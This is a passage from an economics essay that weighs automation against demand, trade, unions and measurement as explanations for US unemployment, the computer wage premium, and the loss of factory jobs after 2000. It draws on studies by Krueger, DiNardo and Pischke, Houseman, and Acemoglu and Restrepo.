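The Commission's case for demand began with the arithmetic that unemployment stays level when output growth equals productivity growth plus labor force growth, minus any fall in working hours. From 1953 to 1960, an extra 0.4 percentage points of output growth a year would have kept unemployment from rising. Like the employment identity, this calculation does not establish a cause, since slower growth in productivity or the labor force would also have kept unemployment level. The Commission acknowledged this and added that these factors affect one another. It focused on demand partly because the government could increase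 spending without giving up the benefits of new technology. Its main evidence was the fall in unemployment under the expansionary policy of the 1960s.

### The 1964 tax cut and the National Commission

When Congress passed the tax cut early in 1964, unemployment was 5.4 percent. It was still about 5 percent at the end of the year, but by the end of 1965 it was down to 4.1 percent, a faster fall than the Council had predicted. By 1966 some of the Council's supporters were calling the decline final proof that the structuralists had been wrong. Unemployment reached a low of 3.3 percent early in 1969.

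The two sides had also disagreed about who would benefit from the tax cut. The Commentary essay doubted that it could do much for miners, packinghouse workers and others whose skills were no longer in demand. The Council had predicted that the groups with the highest unemployment would gain most. The Commission's figures for 1965 support the Council. Unemployment fell from 7.6 to 5.9 percent among people with no more than eight years of schooling, from 4.8 to 4.1 percent among high school graduates without further education, and only from 1.5 to 1.4 percent among college graduates.

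Killingsworth answered that the number of less-educated men in work had fallen between 1965 and 1969, despite the boom, so the twist was continuing. But the total number of less-educated men was also shrinking as older workers retired and better-educated ones replaced them. The share of the labor force with no more than eight years of schooling had dropped from 38 percent in 1952 to 23 percent in 1965. If a group shrinks from 10 million to 8.5 million, its employment falls from 8 million to just under 7 million even if the share with jobs rises from 80 to 82 percent. To support his claim, Killingsworth needed the employment-to-population ratio for men with little schooling, preferably of the same age. An unemployment rate can mislead in the opposite direction, because it can fall when people give up looking for work.

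Congress had created the Commission in August 1964, after hearings on several bills. One bill, printed in the U.S. Senate's *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964), described workers displaced by "automation, industrial relocation, shifts in market demand" and other changes as a major national problem. It required the proposed commission to determine how general unemployment was related to the particular effects of technology. When the Commission finished its report early in 1966, the unemployment rate was 4.0 percent.

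Like Brozen in his 1965 lecture, the Commission distinguished displacement from unemployment. Technology largely determined which people lost their jobs, while aggregate demand determined how many were unemployed and for how long. The Commission wrote that "technology eliminates jobs, not work," but its members still took displacement seriously. An average of 3.9 million Americans were unemployed in 1964, but 14.1 million were unemployed at some point in the year, and between a third and a half of these had lost their jobs permanently or indefinitely. The Commission proposed that the government employ people who could not find other work and guarantee every family a minimum income.

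The Commission was not neutral in the dispute. Solow, who had argued the demand side in his lectures, was one of only two economists among its fourteen members, as a December 1966 review in The New York Review of Books pointed out. The reviewer also questioned whether demand could always make up for displacement. The United States had about 20 million horses in 1910, and their numbers then collapsed as cars, trucks and tractors replaced them. A commission on horse employment in 1907 could have cited decades of growth and recommended more spending to keep every horse at work, but no amount of spending would have saved the horses' jobs, because machines could do the work better and more cheaply.

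This example shows that the Commission's conclusion depended on people still being able to do many tasks at wages employers were willing to pay. It does not show that machines caused the unemployment of the early 1960s, and the fall in unemployment after 1964 suggests that people could still do many such tasks then. The reviewer also argued that even with full employment, machines could shift income from workers to the owners of capital, a question the Commission had left out of its diagnosis.

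### Killingsworth's arithmetic

The tax cut was a poor experiment because it applied to the whole country at once and left no comparison group. Killingsworth accused the Council's supporters of assuming that nothing else had affected unemployment between 1964 and 1969. He estimated that other influences accounted for about three-quarters of the 2.1-point fall.

| Influence | Reduction in the unemployment rate by 1969 |
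|---|---|
| Young men leaving the civilian labor force for the Vietnam War, or enrolling in college because of it | 0.9 points |
| Growth of certain government job and training programs, and a 1965 decision to count people in them as employed | 0.5 points |
| Changes to the definition of unemployment in 1967 | 0.2 points |
| Total | 1.6 points |
| Left for the tax cut and everything else | 0.5 points |

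Adding the 1.6 points back to the low of 3.3 percent gives 4.9 percent. Killingsworth concluded that without these influences unemployment would not have fallen below about 4.9 percent, which was well above the Council's target.

He was right to correct for the changes in definitions, since the 1964 and 1969 rates did not measure quite the same thing. But adding back only the effects of the programs and the definition changes, 0.7 points in all, brings the 1969 rate to 4.0 percent, which was the Council's target. His conclusion therefore depends on the 0.9 points he attributed to young men leaving the labor force.

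In a labor force of about 80 million, 0.9 points is about 720,000 people. Most of the young men who went to war or college would presumably have had jobs otherwise. If employers would have added jobs for them, their absence would barely have changed the unemployment rate. The effect could be as large as 0.9 points only if the number of jobs was more or less fixed and unemployed civilians took the ones these men would have held. But civilians who could take those jobs had not been unemployed for lack of skills. The war's importance in his calculation therefore depends on an assumption that fits the demand view better than his own.

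The timing is also a problem for Killingsworth's argument. Unemployment had already fallen to 4.1 percent by the end of 1965. The 1967 definitions were not yet in use, so for unemployment to have been 4.9 percent without the job programs and the war, those two would have had to lower it by 0.8 points. Even if the programs had already had their full 1969 effect of 0.5 points, the war would have had to supply the other 0.3, a third of its eventual effect, when the large troop increases had only just begun. If instead the programs had reached half their 1969 effect and the war a quarter, unemployment without them would have been about 4.6 percent. That is above the Council's target, but it still leaves a fall of 0.8 points in under two years attributable to the tax cut and other sources of demand.

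The war also increased government spending, which is part of aggregate demand. Killingsworth noted that defense industries provided about half of the new blue-collar jobs between 1965 and 1968, which he saw as a reason to give the tax cut less credit. It is a good reason, but it also shows that employers found blue-collar workers when demand for output rose. The Commission had credited both expansionary policy and the demands of the war.

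Inflation gives Killingsworth's side some support. Consumer prices rose by less than 2 percent in 1965 but by more than 5 percent in 1969, so the very low unemployment of the late 1960s may not have been sustainable. But most of the rise in inflation came after unemployment had reached 4 percent, and Killingsworth had expected shortages of skilled workers to cause trouble before then.

By the late 1970s official opinion had reversed. In October 1963, with unemployment at 5.6 percent, the Council's chairman told senators that structural problems would be no obstacle to reaching 4 percent. In July 1978, with unemployment at 5.7 percent, a later chairman told reporters that policy had to address specific structural problems. Killingsworth thought officials had belatedly recognized the problems the war had hidden, and other economists revived the structural argument after the 2008 recession.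 But unemployment in the 1970s had other possible causes, including higher oil prices and a large generation of young people looking for their first jobs, so high unemployment in 1978 does not show what caused it in 1961.

### Cotton workers in the South

Leaving farming out of the productivity figures made the postwar acceleration look modest, but much of the displacement took place in farming. The Commission reported that the number of farm owners and workers fell from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964. Output per hour on farms grew by 5.7 percent a year, while farm output grew by only 1.4 percent. Many of those who left were Black Southerners with little schooling. They reached the cities when jobs were scarce and unskilled factory work was shrinking, and they faced discrimination. In 1964 the unemployment rate was 9.8 percent for nonwhite workers, about twice the rate for white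 workers.

In *The Decline in Black Teenage Employment*, Cogan (1982) studied one of the groups most affected. Between 1950 and 1970, the share of Black males aged 16 to 19 with a job fell from 46.8 to 27 percent, while the share for white teenagers stayed the same. The whole decline occurred in the South, and elsewhere the Black teenage employment ratio rose. A nationwide slump or change in young people's attitudes to work would not produce that pattern. Cogan traced the decline mainly to the collapse in demand for unskilled farm labor, and found that other industries did not absorb the displaced teenagers.

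Cogan also estimated that the federal minimum wage was an important barrier to nonfarm jobs in the South. Congress had extended it to more of retail trade, construction and services, and Black teenage employment grew much more slowly in the industries where coverage expanded. Machines may have removed the old jobs while the minimum wage kept employers from creating new ones, in which case neither cause alone accounts for the whole loss.

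The labor-force participation rate of Southern Black males aged 16 to 19 fell by 27 percentage points between 1950 and 1970, but *The Decline in Black Teenage Labor-Force Participation in the South, 1900-1970* (Margo and Finegan, 1993) shows that it had been falling continuously since 1900. More teenagers were enrolling in school, and those enrolled were less likely to work. The forces behind both changes were still operating in 1950, so some of the later decline would probably have happened without cotton-picking machines or a wider minimum wage.

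The employment ratio falls by the same amount whether a boy leaves the fields for school or for idleness, though his prospects are very different in the two cases. Schooling and mechanization are also not fully separate explanations for the decline, because some families may have kept their sons in school longer once there was less cotton to pick by hand.

Machines may have pushed workers off the land, or farmers may have bought machines because workers were leaving. The 1965 essay in The New York Review of Books took the second view, attributing the rise in farm productivity to better-paid factory jobs that drew surplus workers away. Hornbeck and Naidu (2013) found an earlier case of departures leading to modernization in *When the Levee Breaks*. The Great Mississippi Flood of 1927 led many Black residents to leave the flooded counties for good, and landowners there went on to modernize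 and use more capital than landowners in similar nearby counties that had not flooded. The flood came before the mechanization of cotton in the 1950s, so it cannot show how many of the later departures were voluntary, but it does show that a fall in farm workers alongside a rise in machines is not enough to prove displacement.

However much each of these causes contributed, the change could hardly have shown in the national unemployment rate. If the employment rate in a group of 800,000 teenagers falls by 20 percentage points, 160,000 fewer of them have jobs, which is 0.2 percent of a labor force of 80 million. Any who stop looking for work do not count as unemployed.

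## Computers and the wage gap of the 1980s and 1990s

Killingsworth had looked at less-educated workers' unemployment rates for signs that demand for them was falling. From about 1980 the debate was about their pay. American college graduates earned 38 percent more than high school graduates in 1979 and 55 percent more in 1989. The pay advantage of experienced workers also seemed to grow, though the pay gap between men and women narrowed.

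Many economists blamed computers for the widening gap. Their theory, skill-biased technological change, was that new technology raised the productivity of educated workers more than that of others, so employers bid up graduates' pay. The main rival explanation was foreign competition, which hurt industries that employed many people with little schooling. Until the early 1990s, researchers tested both explanations mainly against industry totals and national trends, so they could not tell whether using a computer raised a worker's pay.

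### Krueger's computer premium

Krueger (1993), in *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure*, compared individual workers. The Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, had asked people in October 1984 and October 1989 whether they used a computer at work. The share who did rose from 24.6 to 37.4 percent. Krueger had wages for about 13,000 workers in each year and fitted the equation

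log hourly wage = effects of education, experience and other traits + α × C + error,

where C is 1 for workers who use a computer and 0 for the rest. The coefficient α is the pay gap between users and non-users who are alike in every recorded trait. In the 1991 working-paper version, Krueger gives the estimates for 1989 with different traits held constant.

| Traits held constant | Pay premium for computer users |
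|---|---|
| None | 38.4% |
| Education, experience, sex, race, union membership, region and others | 20.6% |
| The same, plus broad occupation | 17.6% |
| The same, with detailed occupation | 13.9% |
| The same, with detailed occupation and industry | 11.4% |

Krueger doubted that he should control for occupation, because computer skills might have helped someone get into a better-paid occupation. But the wage premium for computer use shrank when he held occupation constant, which suggests that it might have shrunk further if the survey had recorded more about each worker.

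Krueger then estimated how much of the rising return to education computers could explain. Each extra year of schooling went with 7.6 percent higher pay in 1984 and 8.6 percent in 1989, a rise of 1.02 percentage points before rounding. Controlling for computer use reduced the rise to 0.64 points, so computers accounted for 37 percent of the original increase. When he let the wage premium for computer use vary with education, that share rose to about 50 percent. These two estimates are the basis of his claim that computers explained between a third and a half of the increase. The claim covers only 1984 to 1989, although the college premium had been rising since 1979.

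Krueger knew that employers might give computers to workers who were already better paid, and he tested for this in several ways. People who used a computer only at work had a wage premium of about 18 percent, compared with 7 percent for people who used one only at home. Among young high school graduates, controlling for test scores, grades and parents' education barely changed a premium of about 11 percent. Temporary employment agencies told him that a typical secretary with computer skills earned $12.77 an hour, while an otherwise identical one without them earned $9.14.

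Other results should have worried Krueger more. Electronic mail had the highest premium of any computer task, probably because senior executives used it, as he noted. Sixty-two percent of the agencies trained their temporary workers in computing before placing them, nearly always at their own expense. Krueger took this as a sign that the skill was valuable, but if an agency could afford to teach it to temps, many other secretaries could presumably have learned it too, and a 40 percent pay gap should not have lasted. *Computers and the Wage Structure* makes a similar objection, that the premium implies computer training was worth about two years of schooling. The figure in Krueger's 1989 equation is 2.5 years.

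### The pencil test

In *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited*, DiNardo and Pischke (1997) ran the same kind of regression on three large German surveys that asked workers which tools they used. The computer premium in Germany was very similar to the American one. But they also found a premium of more than 10 percent for using pens or pencils, and other large premiums for using calculators and telephones and even for sitting down at work.

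This is a placebo test, an analysis run where no effect should exist to see whether one appears anyway. Almost every German worker could use a pencil, so employers had no reason to pay extra for the skill. The premium must have come from other differences between people who wrote at work and those who did not.

A hypothetical firm shows how this can happen. It has 100 office workers who earn $23 an hour and 100 workshop workers who earn $20, and no tool affects anyone's pay. If 90 percent of the office workers and 10 percent of the workshop workers use pencils, pencil users earn 12 percent more than non-users on average. If 80 percent of the office workers and nobody in the workshop use computers, computer users also earn 12 percent more. Holding schooling constant would not remove these gaps if the office workers were paid for abilities that the survey did not record.

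The pencil test therefore shows that Krueger's coefficient cannot be read as the amount by which using a computer raised a worker's pay. It also undermines his estimate, calculated from that coefficient, that computers explained a third to a half of the rising return to education. It does not prove that computer skills were worthless, because the regression could not have separated even a true premium of 5 percent, if there was one, from the effects of the other differences. Nor can anyone find the true premium by subtracting the pencil premium from the computer premium, because employers may have chosen who got computers differently from who needed pencils.

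The test also doesn't show whether computers changed the demand for educated workers. If many companies install accounting software, lay off clerks and hire analysts, analysts' pay rises everywhere, including at firms where they work on paper. Comparing analysts who use computers with analysts who don't would then show no premium, even though computers had raised the pay of both.

*The Returns to Pencil Use Revisited* (Spitz-Oener, 2007) reports that research on the wage effect of computer use practically stopped after the pencil result. Research on demand for graduates continued. *Computing Inequality* (Autor, Katz and Krueger, 1998) found that relative demand for graduates grew strongly from 1940 to 1996. Most of that growth, especially after 1970, came from individual industries employing a more educated workforce, not from the expansion of industries that had always employed many graduates.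 NBER's summary of this research, *How Has Computer Use Changed the Labor Market?*, adds that sectors with high computer use seem to have reorganized work in ways that favored the educated. Computers explain this shift within industries better than a simple loss of whole industries to imports does. But companies that sent their less-skilled work abroad or to contractors would have produced the same pattern.

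### The minimum wage, unions and the supply of graduates

Several other influences on pay changed in the same years. Congress left the federal minimum wage at $3.35 an hour from January 1981 until April 1990, while inflation cut its value by nearly a third. That decline could have lowered pay at the bottom, but it cannot easily explain why the pay gap between graduates and workers in the middle widened.

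Union membership was also falling, from 20 percent of employees in 1983 to 16 percent in 1990. Unions tend to narrow pay differences between skilled and unskilled workers, which fits Krueger's finding that the computer premium was 20.4 percent among non-union workers and 7.8 percent among union members. As membership fell, a larger share of employees worked in non-union jobs, where skill made more difference to pay, so the national return to skill could have risen without any new technology.

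The number of graduates matters as well. In the standard model,

growth of the college premium ≈ (growth of relative demand − growth of relative supply) ÷ σ,

where σ is the percentage by which employers raise the ratio of graduates to other workers when graduates' relative pay falls by 1 percent. Suppose σ is 1.5 and relative demand for graduates grows by 3 percent a year throughout. If their relative supply grows by 4.5 percent a year, the premium falls by about 1 percent a year. If supply growth then slows to 1.5 percent, the premium rises by 1 percent a year, although technology is changing no faster than before. Something like this happened in the United States, where the supply of graduates grew quickly in the 1970s and more slowly in the 1980s.

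Goldin and Katz use a supply-and-demand framework to study the long history of American wages. They attribute most of the growth in demand for educated workers to skill-biased technology, but argue that this growth was steady and that the change in the wage gap in the 1980s came largely from supply. The method's weakness is that researchers cannot observe demand directly, so they infer it from whatever part of the wage change supply does not explain. A fall in the minimum wage or in union membership can therefore be mistaken for a rise in demand for graduates.

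### The timing objection

Card and DiNardo (2002), in *Skill-Biased Technological Change and Rising Wage Inequality*, pointed out that wage inequality stabilized in the 1990s while computers kept improving and spreading. By 1993 nearly half of American workers used a keyboard at work. The timing of the initial rise also fits poorly with computers as the cause. *Computers and the Wage Structure* places most of the post-1979 increase in the early 1980s, and fewer than 10 percent of workplaces had personal computers in 1984. A quarter of workers already used some kind of computer by then, many of them presumably on terminals connected to larger machines, so the early timing does not rule computers out, but it makes them an unlikely main cause of a sudden change.

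Card and DiNardo also argued that the theory fails to explain the pay gaps between men and women and between races. If technology raised the reward for skills that already paid well, it should have widened the gap between men and women, since women earned less. Instead the gap narrowed. One could reply that women used computers more than men did (43 against 32 percent in 1989), but this makes the theory depend on who used computers, and the pencil test had already cast doubt on that version.

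Although overall inequality was stable in the 1990s, the gap between middle and high earners kept widening. The gap between low and middle earners had stopped growing in the late 1980s. The minimum wage could explain much of the change at the bottom in the 1980s, but little of the continuing rise at the top. The Economic Policy Institute's *The failure of automation and skill gaps to explain wage suppression* also calls the technological explanation implausible from the second half of the 1990s onward, partly because automation had not been especially rapid.

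### Routine work

A theory that divides workers only into skilled and unskilled cannot easily explain why the middle lost ground to the top but not to the bottom. Autor, Levy and Murnane's *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003) looked at tasks instead. Programmers can write explicit rules for routine tasks, such as bookkeeping or repetitive assembly, so computers replace the people who do them. In the early decades of computing, programmers could not write such rules for solving unfamiliar problems or managing people, but computers made workers who did these things more productive. Cleaning and truck driving were also hard to program, and computers did little to help the people who did them. Since many routine jobs were in the middle of the pay scale, the task-based theory predicts losses there.

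Autor, Levy and Murnane used the Labor Department's descriptions of occupations to score the tasks in each, then followed employment from 1960 to 1998. Industries that adopted computers faster also moved away from routine tasks faster. The relationship was weaker and statistically indistinguishable from zero in the 1960s, before most of these industries had many computers, so it is less likely that they were already moving away from routine tasks for some older reason. The researchers calculated that the changes in tasks could explain about 60 percent of the shift in demand toward college graduates from 1970 to 1998. They treated the whole association between computers and tasks as causal, but well-managed industries might have bought computers and reorganized work for other reasons.

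### Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate

In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo tried to measure how much of the change in relative wages came from automation in general, including industrial robots and specialized software. They divided American workers into 500 groups by education, age, sex, race and birthplace, and estimated how much work each group had lost to machines:

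task displacement = sum over industries of (share of the group's pay earned in the industry) × (its concentration in routine jobs there, relative to the average) × (percentage fall in labor's share of the industry's income due to automation).

Suppose automation lowers labor's share in one industry by 20 percent and has no effect elsewhere. If a group earns 30 percent of its pay in that industry and is 1.5 times as concentrated in routine jobs as the average worker there, its displacement is 0.3 × 1.5 × 20, or 9 percent. If a group earns 10 percent of its pay there and is half as concentrated in routine jobs, its displacement is 1 percent. This calculation is a shift-share design applied to groups of people instead of regions.

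Wages grew much more slowly from 1980 to 2016 in groups with more displacement, and Acemoglu and Restrepo concluded that automation explained 50 to 70 percent of the change in wage differences between groups. The same groups' wages did not show this pattern before 1980. This is better evidence than Krueger had, because the method avoids the problem found in the pencil study by not comparing people who use a machine with people who don't.

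The main weakness of Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate is that men without degrees who did routine factory work were exposed to imports and the decline of unions as well as to automation. Labor's share of an industry's income can fall for any of these reasons. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore isolated the part of the fall that was associated with robots, software and specialized machinery, and added measures of the other causes to their regressions. The estimate changed little, but if those measures were crude, it would still have included some of the effect of imports or weaker unions. ITIF (2021), a technology policy think tank, had already objected that unions, immigration and the minimum wage all changed at about the time Acemoglu said the divergence began.

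The 50 to 70 percent figure also covers only differences between the groups' average wages. ITIF objected that such averages leave out the enormous gains of the top 5 percent of earners. If two-thirds of the rise in inequality took place within groups, for example, explaining 60 percent of the rest would explain 20 percent of the total.

Later work by Acemoglu and Restrepo makes the causes even harder to separate. According to MIT's *Study*, a university news report, they attributed 52 percent of the growth in income inequality to automation and argued that firms had targeted it at workers who earned more than similar people elsewhere. If a union had won its members high wages and the employer bought machines to avoid paying them, both the wages and the machines contributed to the workers' loss. Separate estimates of the effects of automation and union decline may therefore overlap, and could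 add up to more than 100 percent.

ITIF also objected that productivity grew slowly after 1981, whereas automation had been faster in the 1950s and 1960s, when inequality declined. Krueger had answered an earlier version of this objection. If computers made the 35 percent of workers who used them 10 to 15 percent more productive, average productivity would rise by only 3.5 to 5.3 percent over a decade or more, which other influences could easily hide. According to MIT, Acemoglu and Restrepo's answer is that poor targeting offset 60 to 90 percent of automation's productivity gains. Either answer could be right, but if automation can widen the wage gap while barely raising productivity, slow productivity growth is only weak evidence that it didn't widen the gap.

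## Productivity figures and the loss of American factory jobs after 2000

Slow productivity growth had been an argument against blaming automation for the wage gap. In manufacturing, by contrast, measured productivity grew fast after 2000. Much of that growth had sources other than automation, but its speed led many economists to treat it as proof that machines had replaced factory workers.

American factories employed more than 19 million people at the 1979 peak. They lost 1.4 million jobs over the next ten years, mostly in metals, textiles and clothing, and another 700,000 between 1989 and 2000. Houseman attributes the whole net loss of the 1990s to outsourcing. Manufacturers took on about a million more workers from temporary help agencies, and official statistics count those workers in services rather than manufacturing.

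Between 2000 and 2007, manufacturing lost 3.4 million jobs, or 20 percent, and every industry lost jobs. Factory employment had usually recovered most of its losses after a recession, but this time it did not. By 2016, the loss since 2000 was nearly 5 million jobs. ITIF (2012) calculated that manufacturing lost a larger share of its jobs in the 2000s than in the Great Depression.

### The case for automation

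Between 1979 and 2000, inflation-adjusted manufacturing output grew at 97 percent of the private sector's rate. From 2000 to 2007, it grew slightly faster than private-sector output. If factories kept pace with the economy while employing fewer people, each worker must have been producing much more, and automation was the obvious explanation. Farming seemed to be a precedent, since machines had replaced most farm workers while harvests grew. The job losses also looked like part of a long trend, because manufacturing's share of private employment had been falling since 1953.

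Hicks and Devaraj (2015), in *The Myth and the Reality of Manufacturing in America*, put a number on this argument. The two Ball State University economists used a formula that amounts to

change in jobs = effect of domestic demand + effect of exports − effect of imports − effect of productivity growth.

They applied it to the years 2000 to 2010, when manufacturing lost 5.65 million jobs.

| Cause | Share of the loss | Approximate number of jobs |
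|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | 87.8% | 4.96 million lost |
| Trade (imports and exports together) | 13.4% | 0.76 million lost |
| Domestic demand | −1.2% | 0.07 million gained |

Hicks and Devaraj separately calculated that factories would have needed about 20.3 million workers to make 2010's goods at 2000's productivity. Factories actually employed 12.1 million, so productivity growth apparently accounted for the difference of 8.2 million workers. Hicks and Devaraj warned that this was only an illustration, because customers would have bought less if productivity had not risen. The same objection applies to the 88 percent figure, because the formula behind it, like the employment identity, treats productivity and demand as separate causes.

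Public accounts soon began to describe productivity growth as automation. In a December 2016 interview (Alabama Public Radio, *Economist Says Manufacturing Job Loss Driven By Technology, Not Globalization*, 2016), Hicks said that automation and technological improvement accounted for the vast majority of the losses. Constantin, a blogger who had blamed trade for most of the losses, withdrew that claim partly because of the Ball State figures. In *One Heartbeat Away*, Hicks (2025) still attributed most of the losses between 1990 and 2007 to factory automation.

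The 88 percent figure is hard to reconcile with some of the industry figures behind it. In fabricated metals, output per worker rose by 9 percent over the decade and employment fell by 26 percent. Under the employment identity, productivity would account for 28 percent of that loss, but Hicks and Devaraj attribute 98 percent to it. Their shares for productivity, trade and demand add up to 100 percent in each industry, as they would if productivity's share were whatever trade and demand did not explain.

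Campbell (2017), in *The Myth and Reality of Manufacturing in America*, a blog post named after the Ball State report, objected that the calculation leaves out the years before 2000. The same method implies that factory employment would have risen by 60 percent between 1987 and 2000 without productivity growth. Actual employment was fairly stable in those years because output grew about as fast as productivity. For 2000 to 2010, the Ball State figures imply a rise of only 14 percent without productivity growth. The method assumes that employment would grow as fast as output if productivity stayed the same, so these figures imply that output growth slowed from about 3.7 percent a year to 1.3 percent. The recession of 2007 to 2009 accounts for some of the slowdown, but an explanation of the job losses also has to account for the rest.

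### How computer prices changed the totals

Houseman started from the apparent contradiction that manufacturing's real output had roughly kept pace with the economy for decades while its share of private-sector output in dollars had fallen from 33 percent in 1953 to 13 percent in 2016. Both can be true only if the prices of manufactured goods rose more slowly than other prices. Statisticians calculate real output by dividing dollar output by a price index, so the slower the index rises, the faster real output appears to grow.

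Houseman traced the difference to computers and electronic products, which make up only about 13 percent of manufacturing's value added (the value of its output minus the materials and services it buys). In the rest of manufacturing, prices rose nearly as fast as in the private sector as a whole. Measured computer prices fell because statisticians adjust them for quality, and computers and chips were improving very quickly. In an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Cautionary Details on U.S. Manufacturing Productivity* (2012), she said the price index for computers had fallen by 21 percent a year since the late 1990s. At that rate, a computer factory with flat dollar sales would appear to increase its output by 27 percent a year.

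A hypothetical manufacturing sector shows how much one price index can affect productivity figures. The sector has 1,000 workers, 130 making computers and 870 making everything else, and each produces $100,000 of goods a year. Imports then take 3 percent of each industry's sales, and each industry cuts 3 percent of its workers without installing any machines. New computers sell for the same price as the old ones but are 25 percent better, so the quality-adjusted price index for computers falls by 20 percent.

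| | Without the quality adjustment | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Real output of computers | $12.6 million | $15.8 million |
| Real output of other goods | $84.4 million | $84.4 million |
| Change in the sector's real output | −3% | +0.2% |
| Output per worker in the sector | $100,000 | $103,250 |
| Job loss that the employment identity attributes to productivity | None | All |

Imports caused all the job losses in this example, but with the adjustment, the sector seems to have healthy output and rising productivity.

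Including computers had a large effect on the American figures. From 1979 to 2000, real manufacturing output grew at 97 percent of the private-sector rate, but at only 45 percent when Houseman left computers out of both manufacturing and the private sector. For 2000 to 2016, leaving them out lowered the figure from 63 to 12 percent, and real manufacturing output outside computers grew by only about 0.2 percent a year. From 1977 to 2016, measured output grew by 19,257 percent in computers and by 45 percent in the rest of manufacturing.

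Houseman does not object to adjusting for quality, since buyers do get a better product. But events unrelated to production can affect the adjustments. For example, the computer industry's price indexes later fell more slowly, partly because Intel had changed how it priced older chips.

Computers account for 3.9 million of the 8.2 million workers in the Ball State illustration, more than five times the number of jobs the computer industry actually lost. Houseman calls that result absurd. Her objection matters less for the 88 percent figure, which falls only to about 84 percent when computers are left out of the Ball State table. The figure's main weakness is therefore the way the formula handles productivity in every industry.

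### Other ways to raise measured productivity

Statisticians also adjust car prices for improvements in quality from year to year. Between 2000 and 2007, the number of vehicles made in the United States fell by nearly 5 percent a year, while the industry's measured real output grew by about 3.5 percent a year. In the radio interview, Hicks used a simpler measure that quality adjustments cannot distort, the number of cars made per worker. The average American autoworker made 13 cars a year in 1990 and 18 in 2010, an increase of about 1.6 percent a year. Automation may be responsible for much of that increase, but cars per worker can also rise when a company starts buying parts that its own workers used to make.

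Moving low-paid work elsewhere raises a plant's average output per worker. Suppose a plant has 80 machinists who each add $120,000 of value a year and 20 packers who each add $40,000. Average value added is $104,000. If the company moves the packing to Mexico, the average rises 15 percent to $120,000, although the machinists work as before.

Cheaper imported parts can make productivity appear to grow when it has not. In *Offshoring Bias in U.S. Manufacturing*, Houseman, Kurz and colleagues (2011) studied this effect in manufacturers that switched from American to foreign suppliers. Suppose a carmaker used to pay $400 for four American tires and now pays $200 for four Mexican ones. Price indexes miss this drop in price because they do not compare the old supplier with the new one. Statisticians therefore treat the smaller bill as a purchase of two tires, and the company appears to make the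 same car with fewer parts. Houseman and colleagues estimated that this error added 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points a year to the growth of manufacturing's real value added from 1997 to 2007. That may have been between a fifth and a half of all the growth outside computers.

Imports can also raise average productivity by forcing the plants that use the most labor to close, as they did in the wooden furniture industry. More American makers of upholstered furniture survived, partly because they had fabric cut and sewn in China and added the frames and foam at home. One large surviving plant raised its output per worker both by mechanizing the application of the finish and by switching to ready-to-assemble furniture, which customers put together themselves.

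### What the objection leaves open

Houseman's critique undermines one argument that automation caused the job losses, but does not show that automation had no effect. Her own figures support her least for the years when most of the jobs disappeared. Excluding computers, she puts productivity's share of the gap in employment growth between manufacturing and the private sector at 39 percent for the whole period and 19 percent for 1989 to 2000, but 75 percent for 2000 to 2007. The last figure implies that even outside computers, output per worker grew about 2.7 percentage points a year faster in manufacturing than in the private sector. Rapid automation could produce this difference, but so could offshoring and the closure of labor-intensive plants.

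*Return of the Solow Paradox?* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2014) looked for more direct signs of automation. It compared 387 manufacturing industries from 1980 to 2009 by the share of their investment that went into computers. Industries that invested more heavily in computers seemed to have much faster productivity growth, but nearly all of the difference came from the industries that made computers. Among the others, heavy investors gained a productivity lead of a few percentage points in the late 1990s but had lost it by 2009.

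Computer spending is a crude measure of automation, so Acemoglu and colleagues also used surveys from 1988 and 1993 that asked plants about 17 advanced technologies, including robots and computer-controlled machine tools. Industries that used more of these technologies had faster productivity growth in the 1980s and 1990s, but not after 1999. Their output also fell relative to other industries in the 1990s, and their employment fell even faster. If machines had been cutting costs, these industries should have been selling more. The pattern would fit better with imports driving out the most labor-intensive producers. The timing doesn't fit automation either, because employment in these industries stopped falling relative to the rest of manufacturing at about the time factory employment began to collapse nationally. However, a comparison between industries cannot detect automation that affected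 all of them equally.

*Why Is Manufacturing Productivity Growth So Low?* (Atalay, Hortaçsu and colleagues, 2026) supports Houseman on the importance of computers. It found that computers and electronics accounted for nearly all of manufacturing's measured growth since 1987 in total factor productivity, which compares output with labor, capital and materials combined. But weak growth in total factor productivity does not rule out that machines replaced workers. Suppose a factory pays 100 workers $5 million a year, then replaces half of them with machines that cost $2.4 million a year and produces the same output. Output per worker doubles, but the combined cost of workers and machines falls by only 2 percent, so total factor productivity hardly changes.

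Atalay and colleagues also argue that official statistics undercount quality improvement. Between 1997 and 2023, the consumer price index they used for televisions fell by 15.4 percent a year, while the price index for the output of the American audio and video industry fell by only 1.1 percent. They estimate that such gaps lead statisticians to understate total factor productivity growth in durable goods by about 1.4 percentage points a year. If they are right, American manufacturing has performed better than Houseman's figures suggest. But this does not strengthen the case that automation caused the job losses, because a better television may take just as much labor to make.

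The years after 2010 offer some support for a link between productivity and jobs. Factory employment grew from 2010 to 2017, the second-longest period of growth since the war according to Schmalensee's *Puzzles and Surprises in Employment and Productivity in U.S. Manufacturing* (2018). Productivity growth had slowed sharply by then. In *Recent US Manufacturing Employment* (2017), Lawrence sees a tradeoff between productivity growth and employment, and uses spending patterns to argue that the slowdown was not just a measurement error. But factories were also recovering from a deep recession, and that recovery would have added jobs whatever happened to productivity.

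Some critics of the automation explanation have made equally sweeping claims about trade. The Economic Policy Institute attributed the loss of 3.6 million factory jobs between 2000 and 2007 to growing trade deficits. That is more than the net loss in Houseman's data. If the estimate is right, automation could also have eliminated jobs only if other causes were adding them at the same time.

The job losses are hard to divide between trade and technology because one can cause the other. Pierce and Schott (2016), in *The Surprisingly Swift Decline of US Manufacturing Employment*, linked the losses to a change in American policy that removed the threat of higher tariffs on Chinese goods. They found that plants contributed to the decline by shifting toward less labor-intensive production. Some plants may have installed labor-saving machines, while others may have switched to products that needed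 fewer workers.

Suppose a plant with 100 workers faces competition from cheaper imports, buys machines in response and keeps 60 workers. It would have kept its old methods and all 100 workers if the imports had not arrived, and once they had, it would have closed if it had not bought the machines. The imports therefore eliminated 40 jobs, and the machines then saved the other 60. An analyst who looked only at the plant's productivity and headcount would conclude that automation had eliminated the 40 jobs.

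## The China shock and the attempt to separate trade from technology

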